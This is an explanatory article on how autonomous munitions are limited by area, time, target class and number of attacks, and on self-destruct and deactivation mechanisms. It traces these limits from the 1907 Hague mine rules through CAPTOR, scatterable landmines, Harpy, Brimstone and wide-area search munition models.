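# Limits on where, when and what autonomous munitions may attack, and self-destruction when the limits lapse

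## What the limits are and how a munition enforces them

An autonomous munition is an expendable weapon that, once launched, selects and attacks a target without further human action. The best-known kind is the loitering munition, which can wait in the air over an area before it attacks and which newspapers often call a one-way attack drone. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stresses that users do not know, when they activate such a weapon, which object it will strike, when, or exactly where. Makers and users try to compensate by limiting the munition to a place, a period, a category of target and sometimes a number of attacks, and they often have it destroy or disable itself when a limit lapses.

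"Autonomous" describes what a weapon does, whatever technology it uses. Anews, a Turkish news site, pointed out in November 2026 that military drones are not all autonomous and that autonomous weapons do not all use AI. If a pilot picks the target over a video link and fires, the drone is remote-controlled, however good its autopilot. A landmine may contain no computer, but Boulanin and colleagues count it among the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. Loitering munitions are hard to classify. Most of those in service in 2020 were meant to fly under human supervision, and a model with two modes can be autonomous in one and remote-controlled in the other.

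Guided missiles are harder to tell apart from autonomous munitions, because many of them also home in on a target with no help after launch. The difference is who chose the target. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a "fire and forget" missile as only semi-autonomous if an operator has selected an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too general to count. So a missile fired at the radar on a certain hill is a guided missile, and a munition sent to find any radar of that type within forty square kilometres is an autonomous one, even if both have the same sensor and warhead. The distinction is less sharp than it seems, because a homing missile hits whatever suitable object its sensor finds when it switches on, and only the crew's procedures make it likely that this will be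 the target they chose.

### The four limits

The *engagement area* is the area within which a munition may attack. The *time window* is the period during which it may attack. The *target class* is the category of object it may attack, such as radars or tanks, as identified by its sensors. The *engagement count* is the number of attacks a system may make without new human approval.

Diplomats work with much the same list. States negotiate on mines and autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the CCW's expert group, covers types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements in a single clause. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that limits target types and the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation.

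Each limit rests on a different part of the weapon, and different people set it at different times. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Limit | Part it depends on | Who sets it before launch | Change in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement area | Navigation | Operator, within the munition's range | Possible over a radio link |
| Time window | Clock, with the battery or fuel as outer bound | Operator, within the endurance the maker built in | Possible over a radio link, up to that endurance |
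| Target class | Sensor and classifier | Maker; the operator may choose from a stored list | Rare, though a supervisor may veto a single target |
| Engagement count | The single warhead | Maker, at one per munition; the commander decides how many to launch | None for a munition already in the air |

The division of labour follows fairly closely the scheme of Boulanin and colleagues, in which designers narrow the target type and build in the means of setting an area and a duration, and mission planners then set the values. After activation, people can control the weapon itself by supervising it, vetoing an attack, taking back control or switching it off. All of these require a communication link, and the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can run from milliseconds to minutes. A veto that takes a minute to arrive is little use once a ten-second dive has begun. Without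 a link, the limits stay as they were at launch.

For a single munition, the limit on the number of engagements is the most dependable of the four. The warhead destroys the munition along with the target, so a second attack is physically impossible, without any software to prevent it. But the limit applies to each munition separately, so a commander who launches thirty of them has permitted thirty attacks with one order. This is why the *Rolling Text* refers to the number of engagements that "systems" can undertake, and why Boulanin and colleagues expect a user to know how many munitions an attack can deliver.

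### Checks that compare and a check that recognizes

For a simple munition, the permission to attack comes down to four conditions that must all hold at once:

$$p \in A, \qquad t_1 \le t \le t_2, \qquad s(x) \ge \theta, \qquad n < N$$

Here $p$ is a position, $A$ is the engagement area, and $t$ is the time, with the window running from $t_1$ to $t_2$. The classifier gives the sensor data $x$ a score $s(x)$, which has to reach the threshold $\theta$. The number of attacks already made is $n$, and $N$ is the engagement count.

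The area and time conditions are fixed logic of the form "if x, do y". The computer compares a measured position with a stored boundary and a clock reading with two stored times. Engineers call such a boundary a *geofence* when reaching or crossing it triggers a set action in the vehicle, such as turning back. They can write the comparison in a few lines and test every branch before the weapon leaves the factory. The result can still be wrong if the measurement is wrong, for instance after the loss of satellite navigation. If $p$ stands for the munition's own position, a munition just inside the boundary may also detect an object just outside and dive on it with every condition satisfied. The computer therefore has to check the target's position too, which the munition can only estimate.

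The target class condition differs from the others because $s(x)$ is the output of a recognition step, in which software matches sensor data against a stored profile without understanding it. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a profile may use heat, weight, density, velocity, electromagnetic signature or the shape of an image. Objects outside the target class can share any of these. Raising $\theta$ makes the munition pass over more real targets, while lowering it produces more *false-target attacks*, which are attacks on objects that the munition wrongly identified as members of its target class.

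A munition that uses hand-written rules instead of machine learning can still attack the wrong thing. A rule such as "attack any heat source of this size" is deterministic, but a tractor with a hot engine may satisfy it. Boulanin and colleagues point out that even rule-based weapons are hard to predict, because the result depends on what is there at the time. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because the people who use the classifier may be unable to explain or foresee its outputs. An enemy also has a strong incentive to put out decoys.

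An attack can also be wrong when the classifier has identified the target correctly. The target profile describes physical properties, but the law of war protects people and objects according to what they are doing, which can change. An incoming missile is military by its nature, but a house that soldiers were using stops being a lawful target once they have left it for good, even though it still looks the same to a sensor. An attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack is called an *unintended engagement*. The term covers every false-target attack, as well as an attack on a correctly recognised type of radar that belongs to one's own side.

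The simple limits help the difficult one by reducing the number of vehicles the classifier examines. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a classifier wrongly accepts one in a hundred of the ordinary vehicles it examines, that its errors are independent, and that the munition passes over 200 such vehicles without meeting a real target. The chance that it attacks at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, about 87%. Halving the area, so that it passes over 100, reduces the chance to about 63%. That is still terrible, but the improvement required no better sensor. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that mistakes one model of bus for a target will probably mistake the next bus of that model too. A small area that contains a depot for those buses could therefore be worse than a large empty one.

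### Becoming harmless

When the time window closes, the software stops permitting attacks, but the munition is still in the air with an explosive charge in it. Boulanin and colleagues mention three fail-safe actions that designers can tie to a lapsed limit or a malfunction: stop, self-destruct, or return to a specific area.

The terms for permanent measures come from mines. In *self-destruction*, a mechanism built into or attached to the munition automatically destroys it. In *self-neutralization*, a built-in mechanism automatically disables the munition but leaves the body and usually the explosive in place. In *self-deactivation*, the munition is disabled because a part it needs, such as its battery, is irreversibly exhausted. The CCW's mine treaty, *Amended Protocol II* (1996), defines self-neutralization and self-deactivation similarly. *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV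 Mines* (2002), a United States paper on anti-vehicle mines, compares self-destruction to an alarm clock, self-neutralization to a microwave oven that switches itself off at a set time, and self-deactivation to a flashlight.

Self-destruction and self-neutralization are active mechanisms. A timer has to run, a circuit has to close and, for self-destruction, a charge has to go off. If any step fails, the weapon remains lethal. Self-deactivation is passive, because the battery runs down whether or not anything else works, and a defective battery only makes the weapon safe sooner.

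The United States' claim that self-deactivation always works is true only if the exhausted part is essential to every way the munition can explode. If a hard knock can still set off the fuze (the device that fires the explosive), the munition remains dangerous after its battery runs out. The United States conceded in its paper that nobody can predict exactly when self-deactivation will make a munition safe, and that the body stays where it is. It therefore recommended using both methods, with an active mechanism to end the danger on schedule and the battery as a backup in case the mechanism fails.

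Battery exhaustion works less well as a backup in flying munitions than in mines. A mine stays where it is when its battery dies. If one battery powers both the motor and the fuze of a flying munition, the munition also comes down when the battery runs out, wherever it happens to be. The battery therefore enforces a firm time limit but does not keep the munition within the engagement area. A munition with a fuel engine may come down while its fuze still has power.

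Self-destruction is itself dangerous because the explosion may injure people below. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the American military's safety standard for fuzes, prohibits enabling self-destruction until the weapon has been launched and its arming delay has passed. The delay keeps the warhead inert until it is clear of the people who launched it. The standard requires a self-destruct feature only where the requirements for the particular weapon call for one. For torpedoes and sea mines, it requires *sterilization*, which makes the fuze incapable of firing, after a specified time and events or once the weapon can no longer function reliably.

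Abort and return are a separate category because neither disables the weapon. An *abort* breaks off an attack, but the munition may resume searching and soon attack something else. A *return* takes the munition to a place where its owners can recover it. This avoids an explosion, but it requires the motor, navigation and landing all to work, and the munition may still be live when people approach it.

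### One invented sortie

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy an enemy radar somewhere in a valley. The brigade has one battery-powered loitering munition to spare, with a video link to an operator who can abort an attack but does not have to approve it.

At 13:40 the operator sets the limits. The engagement area is a rectangle of 8 by 5 kilometres, the time window runs from 14:10 to 14:50, and the target class is one type of radar from the maker's list. The engagement count is one, since the munition has one warhead. If it finds no target, it is to fly to waste ground inside the rectangle and destroy itself at 14:55. Any of the four limits can already be wrong. A mistyped coordinate moves the rectangle, and the munition's fixed logic will enforce the wrong one. The map may be too old to show the refugee camp in the valley. The maker may have defined the radar's profile too loosely, and the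 operator has no way to notice. If a neighbouring unit also sends a munition after the same radar, there may be two attacks in the valley, although each commander planned for only one.

The munition takes off at 14:00, and its fuze arms after the delay. It reaches the rectangle at 14:08, two minutes early, and the clock check blocks any attack until 14:10. If its clock were five minutes fast, the window would have opened before the munition arrived. The area check also depends on accurate navigation. If the position estimate has drifted by 600 metres, the munition searches a strip of land outside the rectangle while its computer places it inside.

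At 14:21 the sensor picks up a signal that resembles the radar's but comes from a civilian weather station. The score falls just short of the threshold, so the munition flies on. Only the recognition step protected the station, because it was inside the area, the time window was still open, and the warhead was unused.

A stronger signal appears at 14:33, the score passes the threshold, and the munition dives. This time recognition has failed, and the operator sees on the video that the target is a decoy, a transmitter on a trailer parked beside a farmhouse. The operator sends an abort, which arrives four seconds later, and the munition climbs away. If the enemy had jammed the link, or the operator had been watching another screen, fragments would have hit the farmhouse and the attack would have used up the engagement count on a decoy.

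When the window closes at 14:50, the software blocks further attacks and steers the munition towards the waste ground. If the clock had frozen at 14:40, the munition would have kept searching, and only its battery would have limited how long.

The self-destruct circuit should fire at 14:55. If it does, fragments fall on the waste ground, provided the munition's navigation was accurate. If a connection has broken, the munition keeps circling until its battery runs out at about 15:10, then comes down somewhere along the circle or downwind of it. The flat battery may well have disabled the fuze, but the explosive is still in the field, and a clearance team that finds it has to treat it as live.

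## 1907 to the 1980s: mines and torpedoes required to become harmless

States first wrote limits of this kind into a treaty in 1907, out of concern about naval mines, which exploded no matter whose ship struck them. The historian Richard Dunley, in *Mines*, calls the early naval mine the most basic form of autonomous weapon, because no person decided to fire it.

Russia and Japan were the first to use mines on a large scale, in their war of 1904–05. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906) includes a Navy memorandum on the 3,000 to 5,000 mines the two sides had anchored around Port Arthur, a harbour in north-east China. The mooring chains corroded or chafed through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in smooth weather. If it broke near the seabed,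 the weight of the remaining chain held the mine just under the surface, out of sight.

In September 1905 an American squadron steamed safely past the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a drifting mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists 19 ships lost to such mines off China between 1904 and 1906, 12 of them from neutral countries. According to Dunley, China told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that mines had killed five or six hundred of its civilians. *The Peace Conference*, a July 1907 report in the newspaper The Press, describes the dead as fishermen and sailors.

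The American letter of 1906 already contained two of the four limits. It accepted mines as legitimate weapons only if there was reasonable control over the area they affected and how long they stayed destructive. The Navy wanted to prohibit unanchored mines altogether, because it expected endless argument over what counted as "a limited time". If states did allow them, the Navy thought they should stay live no longer than a torpedo runs. It answered the objection that a fleeing fleet might need to mine a channel in a hurry by saying that the belligerent's remedy was "to improve his contact mine".

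### The rules of Hague Convention VIII

Britain went to The Hague hoping to ban mines, and Dunley blames German and American opposition for its failure. The Spectator (1907) reported that Russia and Japan, the two countries that had just used mines against each other, both wanted to prohibit the unanchored kind entirely. The conference settled on a compromise. Article I of the convention, in the text that the U.S. State Department has published, forbids the use of mines and torpedoes that do not meet these conditions:

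- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The one-hour limit for a drifting mine starts when control of it is lost, which may be later than when it is laid. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, gives two purposes for the limit, which were to let a warship escape a pursuer and to reduce the danger to innocent shipping afterwards. The limit also roughly restricted the area a mine could reach. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts two nautical miles in an hour, whereas some of the Port Arthur mines had reached the coasts of Japan.

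An anchored mine needs no timer to comply with the rule, because breaking loose from its cable both makes it dangerous to uninvolved ships and triggers the safety measure. For instance, the pull of the cable can hold the firing mechanism in its armed position, so that the mine is disarmed if the cable breaks. The Navy had said in 1906 that such mines "certainly can be made", and that it could easily alter its own, which did not yet meet the standard.

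A mine that stayed on its mooring had no deadline. Article III obliged states only to "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", the phrase the Navy had warned about. States also had to announce the danger zones once they stopped watching the mines, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit".

Under Article VI, states whose mines did not yet comply undertook only to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline or inspection. The convention does not specify whether they could lay the old mines in the meantime, but the article would have had little purpose if they could not. The Ottoman Empire refused any commitment to convert its mines, in a reservation recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*.

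### The two world wars

Under Article VII, the convention applied only if every belligerent had joined it. Russia never joined (Plotnikov 2025, *International Law on Naval Mines*), so once it entered the First World War in August 1914, the convention, strictly speaking, bound none of the countries fighting.

Dunley writes that Germany used mines from the start of the First World War with little regard for neutrals. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called the mine "a hellish device", but within weeks his cabinet was discussing minefields aimed at neutral ships, and in October 1914 he ordered mining "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley argues that mines were cheap and effective, and that each navy expected its opponents to use them regardless of the treaty.

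It is harder to establish how many of the mines met the technical standard. *Peril from Drifting Mines*, a wartime newspaper article in Papers Past, gives Dutch figures for the 918 mines washed up in the Netherlands by early 1916: 484 British, 58 French, 175 German and 201 of unknown origin. Moorings on both sides were evidently breaking in large numbers. But a mine on a beach does not prove a breach of the rule, because one that had disarmed itself when its cable parted would wash ashore too. The neutral Dutch government was careful not to indicate which mines were still live. The article repeats a claim that very few of the German mines were dead, but it comes from a writer in a wartime British magazine and is not based on a count. According to the marine institute VLIZ, people deactivated the mines they found on Belgian beaches and often used them as decoration, so they evidently did not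 assume the mines were already safe.

The lack of a deadline for anchored mines had a longer-lasting effect. More than eight years after the armistice, a minister told the British parliament that five derelict war mines had been found in the past twelve months, some on beaches and some in fishing gear (Hansard, 1927). The problem returned almost as soon as the next war began, when fifteen German mines came ashore in Britain in a single fortnight in November 1939 (Hansard, 1939). Neither record shows whether the mines were live. By the end of the war the two sides had laid about 500,000 naval mines, according to a count cited by the Naval Submarine League. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, considered the mining campaigns of both wars ample proof of how little the 1907 conference had controlled.

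### Sterilizers and selective sensors

Navies eventually added the missing time limit to mines, using a sterilizer that disables the fuze after a set period whether or not the mooring has held. The United States mined Haiphong harbour and other North Vietnamese waterways in 1972 and had to clear them the following year. Most of the mines had already sterilized themselves by then, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, but merchant ships could not safely enter the harbour while any might still be live.

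Sensors also changed. An *influence mine* fires without contact when it detects effects such as a passing vessel's magnetism, its noise or the change in water pressure beneath it. These mines can be somewhat selective, because a large steel ship produces different effects from a wooden fishing boat. They also fall outside the wording of the 1907 convention, which covers only "automatic contact mines". Plotnikov finds that the military manuals he examined either apply the old rules to influence mines or avoid the question.

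The Chatham House workshop was more permissive about mines that can discriminate. It concluded that they need not become inactive when they break loose, because their users should program them to attack only legitimate targets. That relies heavily on the sensor. A drifting mine enters waters that nobody considered when choosing its settings, where its classifier may encounter ships the designers never tested it against.

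CAPTOR, an American mine of the 1970s, went furthest in selecting targets. The name is short for "encapsulated torpedo". The weapon was a capsule moored to the seabed with a Mk 46 homing torpedo inside, and the National Academies describe it as a design specifically for use against the fast, deep-running submarines of the time. It worked in stages:

1. An aircraft or submarine laid the mines in a line across a route, and each capsule floated up on its cable to a preset depth.
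2. A passive sonar listened for vessels. According to the reference service Military Periscope, the capsule also contained a threat analyzer and a library of acoustic signatures.
3. The computer compared the sound with what it had stored. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by veterans of a patrol squadron, explains that it could distinguish ships from submarines and attacked only submerged targets.
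4. The capsule released the torpedo, which followed the sound to the submarine's hull and exploded.

CAPTOR thus combined limits on area, time and target class in one weapon. The mooring fixed the centre of the engagement area, and the torpedo's range set its outer edge, well beyond the capsule. Power limited how long the sonar could listen, and fuel limited how long the torpedo could run. If the torpedo missed, the 1907 rule on torpedoes applied to it, even though the capsule was not a contact mine. Each capsule could make only one attack.

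Restricting the target class to submerged vessels did most to protect civilians, because merchant ships and fishing boats do not travel submerged. A sensor that reliably distinguishes submerged vessels from those on the surface therefore also separates almost all military targets from almost all civilians. Few targets on land are so well separated from civilians. The remaining risk fell mainly on friendly and neutral submarines, which belong to the same broad class as the enemy's.

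This selectivity was expensive. The Naval Submarine League put the price of each CAPTOR at about $350,000 in 1985 and observed that its cost and narrow mission limited it to a few regions. By 2001 the U.S. Navy was withdrawing most of its CAPTORs. It is now developing a moored torpedo again, called Hammerhead.

### Landmines that expire

On land, the United States put its effort into the timer. In the 1970s and 1980s it built a family of *scatterable mines*, which artillery, aircraft or ground dispensers throw across the surface. A description published by the Federation of American Scientists gives the attraction for commanders, who could now place minefields in enemy-held or contaminated ground that no engineer could reach. The mines fell in no clear pattern, and every type had an active life after which it destroyed itself. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace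 Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) lists the timers:

| System | How it delivers mines | Mines per load | Self-destruct time | Who sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAM | Artillery shell | 36 anti-personnel | 4 or 48 hours | Factory |
| RAAMS | Artillery shell | 9 anti-tank | 4 or 48 hours | Factory |
| MOPMS | Portable dispenser | 17 anti-tank, 4 anti-personnel | 4 hours, extendable up to three times | Preset, with extension by the user |
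| Gator (Air Force version) | Jet aircraft | 72 anti-tank, 22 anti-personnel | 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days | Pilot, before release |
| Volcano | Vehicle or helicopter | 960 in a full dispenser | 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days | Crew, at launch |
| GEMSS | Towed trailer | 800 | 5 or 15 days | Operator |

An anti-tank mine of this family draws its power from a reserve cell, a battery that stays inert until activated. A safe-and-arming device keeps the explosive train interrupted until it senses the conditions of a real launch. The mine lands, arms and waits with its magnetic fuze live while a timer counts down. If no vehicle has set it off when the time expires, the timer fires the detonator and destroys the mine. If self-destruction fails, the cell runs down and leaves the electric detonator without current, the backup that the United States recommended in its 2002 paper.

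The military reason for the timers was that the army laying the mines expected to cross the same ground later. Engineers can map mines they bury by hand and lift them afterwards, but nobody can map mines that a shell scatters at random some twenty kilometres away, and an advancing army cannot stop to search for them. With a four-hour timer, a commander could block a road in the morning and plan to attack along it in the afternoon. The National Research Council lists the killing of friendly troops among the disadvantages of the mines then in service. MOPMS gave its users the most control, since they could prolong the minefield or detonate it by command if the plan changed.

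Civilians benefited too, if the mechanisms worked. The harm that a minefield does to them is roughly

$$H \approx N \times T \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of mines, $T$ is the time each stays live, and $r$ is the rate at which civilians set off a live mine. A timer shortens $T$. The 36 mines from one ADAM shell, set to 48 hours, add up to 1,728 mine-hours of danger. A single M16, an older American mine with no self-destruct mechanism, adds up to about 87,600 if it lies in a field for ten years, or as much as fifty such shells. Setting aside mines whose timers fail, the gain is very large.

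The designers and armies of the period assumed that a timer would settle the harm left after the fighting. But a timer does not change $r$, which depends on who sets the weapon off while it is live. $r$ also varies over time, and may be highest in the first hours, when people are fleeing along the roads that the mines are there to block. Once on the ground, an ADAM mine throws out three or four thin trip wires, each six metres long. A pull of about a kilogram on any of them sends up a charge that kills within six to ten metres, and a soldier, a child or a goat can pull that hard. The National Research Council says that the mines could not distinguish combatants from noncombatants.

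The Hornet anti-tank mine, which was entering American service in 2001, did more to select its targets. It detected vehicles with seismic and acoustic sensors, and when an armoured one came within 100 metres, it launched a submunition to attack from above. But it self-destructed only after 30 days, twice the longest setting in the older family. It also had an anti-handling device, which detonated the mine when anyone disturbed it.

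## The 1980s to the 2000s: munitions that search an assigned area

A mine lies in place until a target comes near, so the harm it can do depends mostly on where it is laid and how long it stays live. From the 1980s, armed forces also developed munitions that fly out and search for a target. The further such a munition searches, the more objects it passes over and could attack by mistake.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

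One of the first munitions to search an assigned area was an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, the American cruise missile. The land-attack Tomahawk of the time navigated by comparing the ground below with a stored map, which doesn't work over water, so the anti-ship version carried a radar seeker instead. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the crew launched the missile in the general direction of the enemy ship. Some distance short of the ship's expected position, the missile began to weave from side to side in search of it. It used a passive receiver to detect enemy radar transmissions and its own radar to lock on to a target.

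Setting the search area was difficult because the ship kept moving while the missile was in flight. A missile flying at 900 km/h takes half an hour to reach a ship 450 km away. At 30 knots, the ship can travel about 28 km in any direction in that time, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the radius doubles and the area grows to about 9,700 square kilometres. The missile would probably miss the ship if the crew set a small search area, but an area large enough to include the ship might take the missile past many other vessels.

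*OTH Targeting*, a 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article on attacking ships over the horizon, asked whether the Navy had spent millions of dollars on a missile it could not use at sea because the crew could not see the target. It also asked whether anyone could know if friendly or neutral ships were near the target, or assess the damage afterwards.

The missile is also hard to classify as either a guided missile or an autonomous munition. The crew meant to hit one particular ship, but over a large stretch of sea the seeker might find another first.

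The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994 and converted the missiles for land attack, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. When it tried the Tomahawk against a moving ship again, a surveillance aircraft sent the ship's current position to a control centre, which passed it to the missile in flight over a radio link, according to C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015). Such updates shrink the area that a missile has to search, but only while the link works.

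### Harpy

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars by homing in on their transmissions. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* classes it as an anti-radiation system. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, the Harpy can stay over an area for up to nine hours and attack radars there without human supervision. CEPA adds that people often cite it as an example of a fully autonomous weapon.

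Harpy's long endurance counters a tactic that radar crews use against ordinary anti-radar missiles. Those missiles have only a short time to find their target, so a crew can switch its radar off and wait. Harpy can circle for nine hours, so even if it hits nothing, it can be useful by forcing the crew to keep the radar off for that long, which leaves the air defences blind.

Harpy's target class is fairly safe, for much the same reason as CAPTOR's was. Most civilian objects, such as buses and tractors, do not transmit radar signals, so Harpy's sensor does not detect them. It could still attack the wrong transmitter, such as an airport's radar, a friendly force's radar or a cheap decoy. The signal also does not show what is beside the antenna. A truck-mounted radar may move from open country to a site next to a hospital between Harpy's takeoff and its attack.

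### Brimstone

Britain developed the Brimstone missile to attack Soviet tanks, which are hard to tell apart from other vehicles. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, Britain cancelled the project in 1990, restarted it in 1992 and brought the missile into service only in 2005. Brimstone weighs about 50 kg. Its designers started from the American Hellfire missile but gave it a sturdier airframe so that fast jets could carry it. They also replaced Hellfire's laser guidance with a radar seeker, so nobody has to keep a laser beam on the tank until the missile arrives. The 94 GHz radar works through rain, smoke and dust.

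Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a presentation by a squadron leader, lists what the crew enters before launch: the target's position, a distance at which the missile starts to search, a distance at which it stops, a distance at which it destroys itself, and a mode of attack. The flight then goes as follows:

1. The missile flies out towards the target position, avoiding the terrain.
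2. At the start-search distance the seeker begins to sweep the ground ahead and classify what it detects.
3. If an object passes the classifier as a target, the missile tracks it and attacks.
4. If the missile reaches the stop-search distance without finding a target, it stops looking, flies on to the self-destruct distance and destroys itself.

Brimstone's designers set its self-destruct limit as a distance, whereas the scatterable mines had used a time limit. For a fast missile the two are nearly equivalent. Defense Media Network gives Brimstone's original range as 12 km, which a supersonic missile covers in well under a minute.

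The crew can also use Brimstone as a conventional guided missile. CSIS, an American think tank, distinguishes a direct mode, in which the pilot designates the target before release, from an indirect mode for targets beyond the line of sight, in which the missile searches a designated "kill box". Brimstone is an autonomous munition only in the indirect mode.

In evaluation trials in 2005, the Royal Air Force fired 22 Brimstone missiles at stationary and moving targets, and Mulholland reports 21 hits. This is good evidence that Brimstone hits tanks on a test range, although 22 firings are too few to establish the hit rate precisely (it could plausibly be below 80%). The trials provide much less evidence about how often Brimstone attacks false targets, because Mulholland does not say how many civilian vehicles or other non-targets were on the range. If there were none, the trials could not have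 tested this.

### LOCAAS and the mathematics of search

The US Air Force planned a cheaper and slower weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying munition that would search an area for missile launchers, air defence sites, tanks and artillery. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes* (Gillen, 2001), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes it as the service's main munition of this kind in laboratory development. The Army was working with the research agency DARPA on a similar munition of about 100 pounds, with a laser radar and 45 minutes of cruising time, according to *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003).

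Gillen describes a typical mission. An enemy launcher fires a missile and drives away. Satellites detect the launch, a command aircraft relays the estimated position, and a patrolling fighter flies there and releases its munitions. Meanwhile, the area that may contain the launcher grows with the square of the delay. At 40 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within about 50 square kilometres after six minutes and about 200 after twelve. The anti-ship Tomahawk had the same problem, but its search area could contain neutral ships rather than civilian traffic.

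Several officers and engineers at the institute worked out what happens when a munition searches such an area. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, gives the basic result. Suppose that non-targets which might fool the classifier lie scattered at random over the area, with an average density of $d$ per square kilometre, and that the classifier wrongly accepts each one with probability $p$. The munition searches an area $A$ once. If it happens to meet $k$ such objects, the chance that it makes no mistake is $(1-p)^k$. The number $k$ follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for things scattered independently, with mean $dA$. Averaging over all possible values of $k$ gives

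$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{(dA)^k e^{-dA}}{k!}\,(1-p)^k = e^{-pdA}$$

So if no true target is present, the chance that the munition attacks a false one is

$$1 - e^{-pdA}$$

In an example with invented figures, each square kilometre contains 5 vehicles that the classifier could mistake for targets, and it wrongly accepts 1 in 100 of them. A munition that searches 20 square kilometres will on average pass 100 such vehicles, and the chance of a false-target attack is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. If it searches only 2 square kilometres, it passes 10 on average and the chance is 9.5%. The chance is also 9.5% if it searches the full 20 square kilometres with a classifier that wrongly accepts only 1 vehicle in 1,000. The chance depends only on the product of the false-acceptance rate $p$, the density of such vehicles $d$ and the area searched $A$, so a tenfold cut in any one of them has the same effect.

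An improvement in $p$ is harder to verify than a smaller box, because a planner can measure the box on a map but $p$ has to be estimated from tests. To be 95% confident that a classifier accepts no more than 1 non-target in 1,000, testers would need to show it about 3,000 different non-targets and see it reject every one. They would also have to choose non-targets like those it will meet in war.

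The density is uncertain too. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, state that planners can get all the figures they need from the sensor's specification and intelligence on the enemy's order of battle. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, likewise considers the density readily available from intelligence. That seems optimistic, since an order of battle lists the enemy's units and most of the vehicles that matter here belong to civilians. Jacques is more careful, noting that a munition looking for a missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one with the same sensor looking for a command van around a highway intersection.

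These errors also mattered to the military because a munition that attacks the wrong object is lost. Jacques calls the false-target attack rate (the product $pd$) the most critical factor in the success of such weapons. In a case with a search area of 50 square kilometres, he finds that success falls rapidly once the rate exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre. The rate in the invented example above is 0.05 per square kilometre.

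### The cost of a smaller area

A smaller search area is more likely to exclude the true target. Kish and colleagues derive formulas for a munition that spirals outward from the target's reported position, and we can use them to extend the example. Suppose that the reported position is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 1 km north–south and 1 km east–west, and that the munition recognizes the true target 80% of the time when it passes over it. The other figures stay the same.

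| Circle searched | Target lies inside it | Munition attacks the true target | Munition attacks a false target | False-target attack if there is no true target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 27% | 21% | 8% | 9.5% |
| 8 km² | 72% | 49% | 22% | 33% |
| 20 km² | 96% | 60% | 31% | 63% |

At 2 square kilometres the munition rarely does any harm, but it also usually fails. Going from 8 to 20 square kilometres adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success and about nine to the chance of a false-target attack, which many commanders might accept. The last column is more worrying because if the target drove off before the munition arrived, or was never there, the larger area adds thirty points to the chance of a false-target attack and has no benefit. When a true target is present, bystanders are somewhat safer because the munition may be used up on it, so a search based on a false report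 is the most dangerous kind.

More accurate intelligence about the target's position helps more than a larger circle or a stricter classifier. If the standard deviation of the error in the reported position falls to 300 metres, the 2-square-kilometre circle contains the target 97% of the time.

Kish and colleagues also look for the classifier threshold that gives the best chance of a correct attack while keeping the chance of a false one under a cap. They consider the cap crucial if military users are to accept autonomous operation. In one of their examples, the munition sweeps a rectangle with one target and on average 25 non-targets. With no cap, the best threshold gives a 53.5% chance of attacking the target and a 31.8% chance of attacking a non-target. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20% lowers the chance of a correct one by only about 5 percentage points, to 48.3%.

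Their results are more unsettling when the threshold changes during the flight. Without a cap, the mathematically best plan is to start with a strict threshold and keep relaxing it until, near the end, the munition accepts every object it meets as a target. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It follows from their goal of maximizing the chance of hitting the target. An unused munition adds nothing to that chance, so attacking an unlikely target at the end does not reduce it. For the people below, a munition that destroys itself over an empty field is much better than one that attacks an unlikely target. A tight cap largely removes the tactic, with little loss of effectiveness in this example, since the changing threshold raised the chance of success by at most 3.4 percent.

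A stricter threshold works poorly when the search area is far too large. In another example, the munition may search out to ten times the standard deviation of the target's position, an area with nearly 400 expected non-targets. Keeping false attacks under 20% with one fixed threshold would require a threshold so strict that the munition attacks the true target only 5.7% of the time. Kish and colleagues get much better results when the munition can switch its sensor off partway out, which in effect shrinks the engagement area.

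### Testing the assumptions

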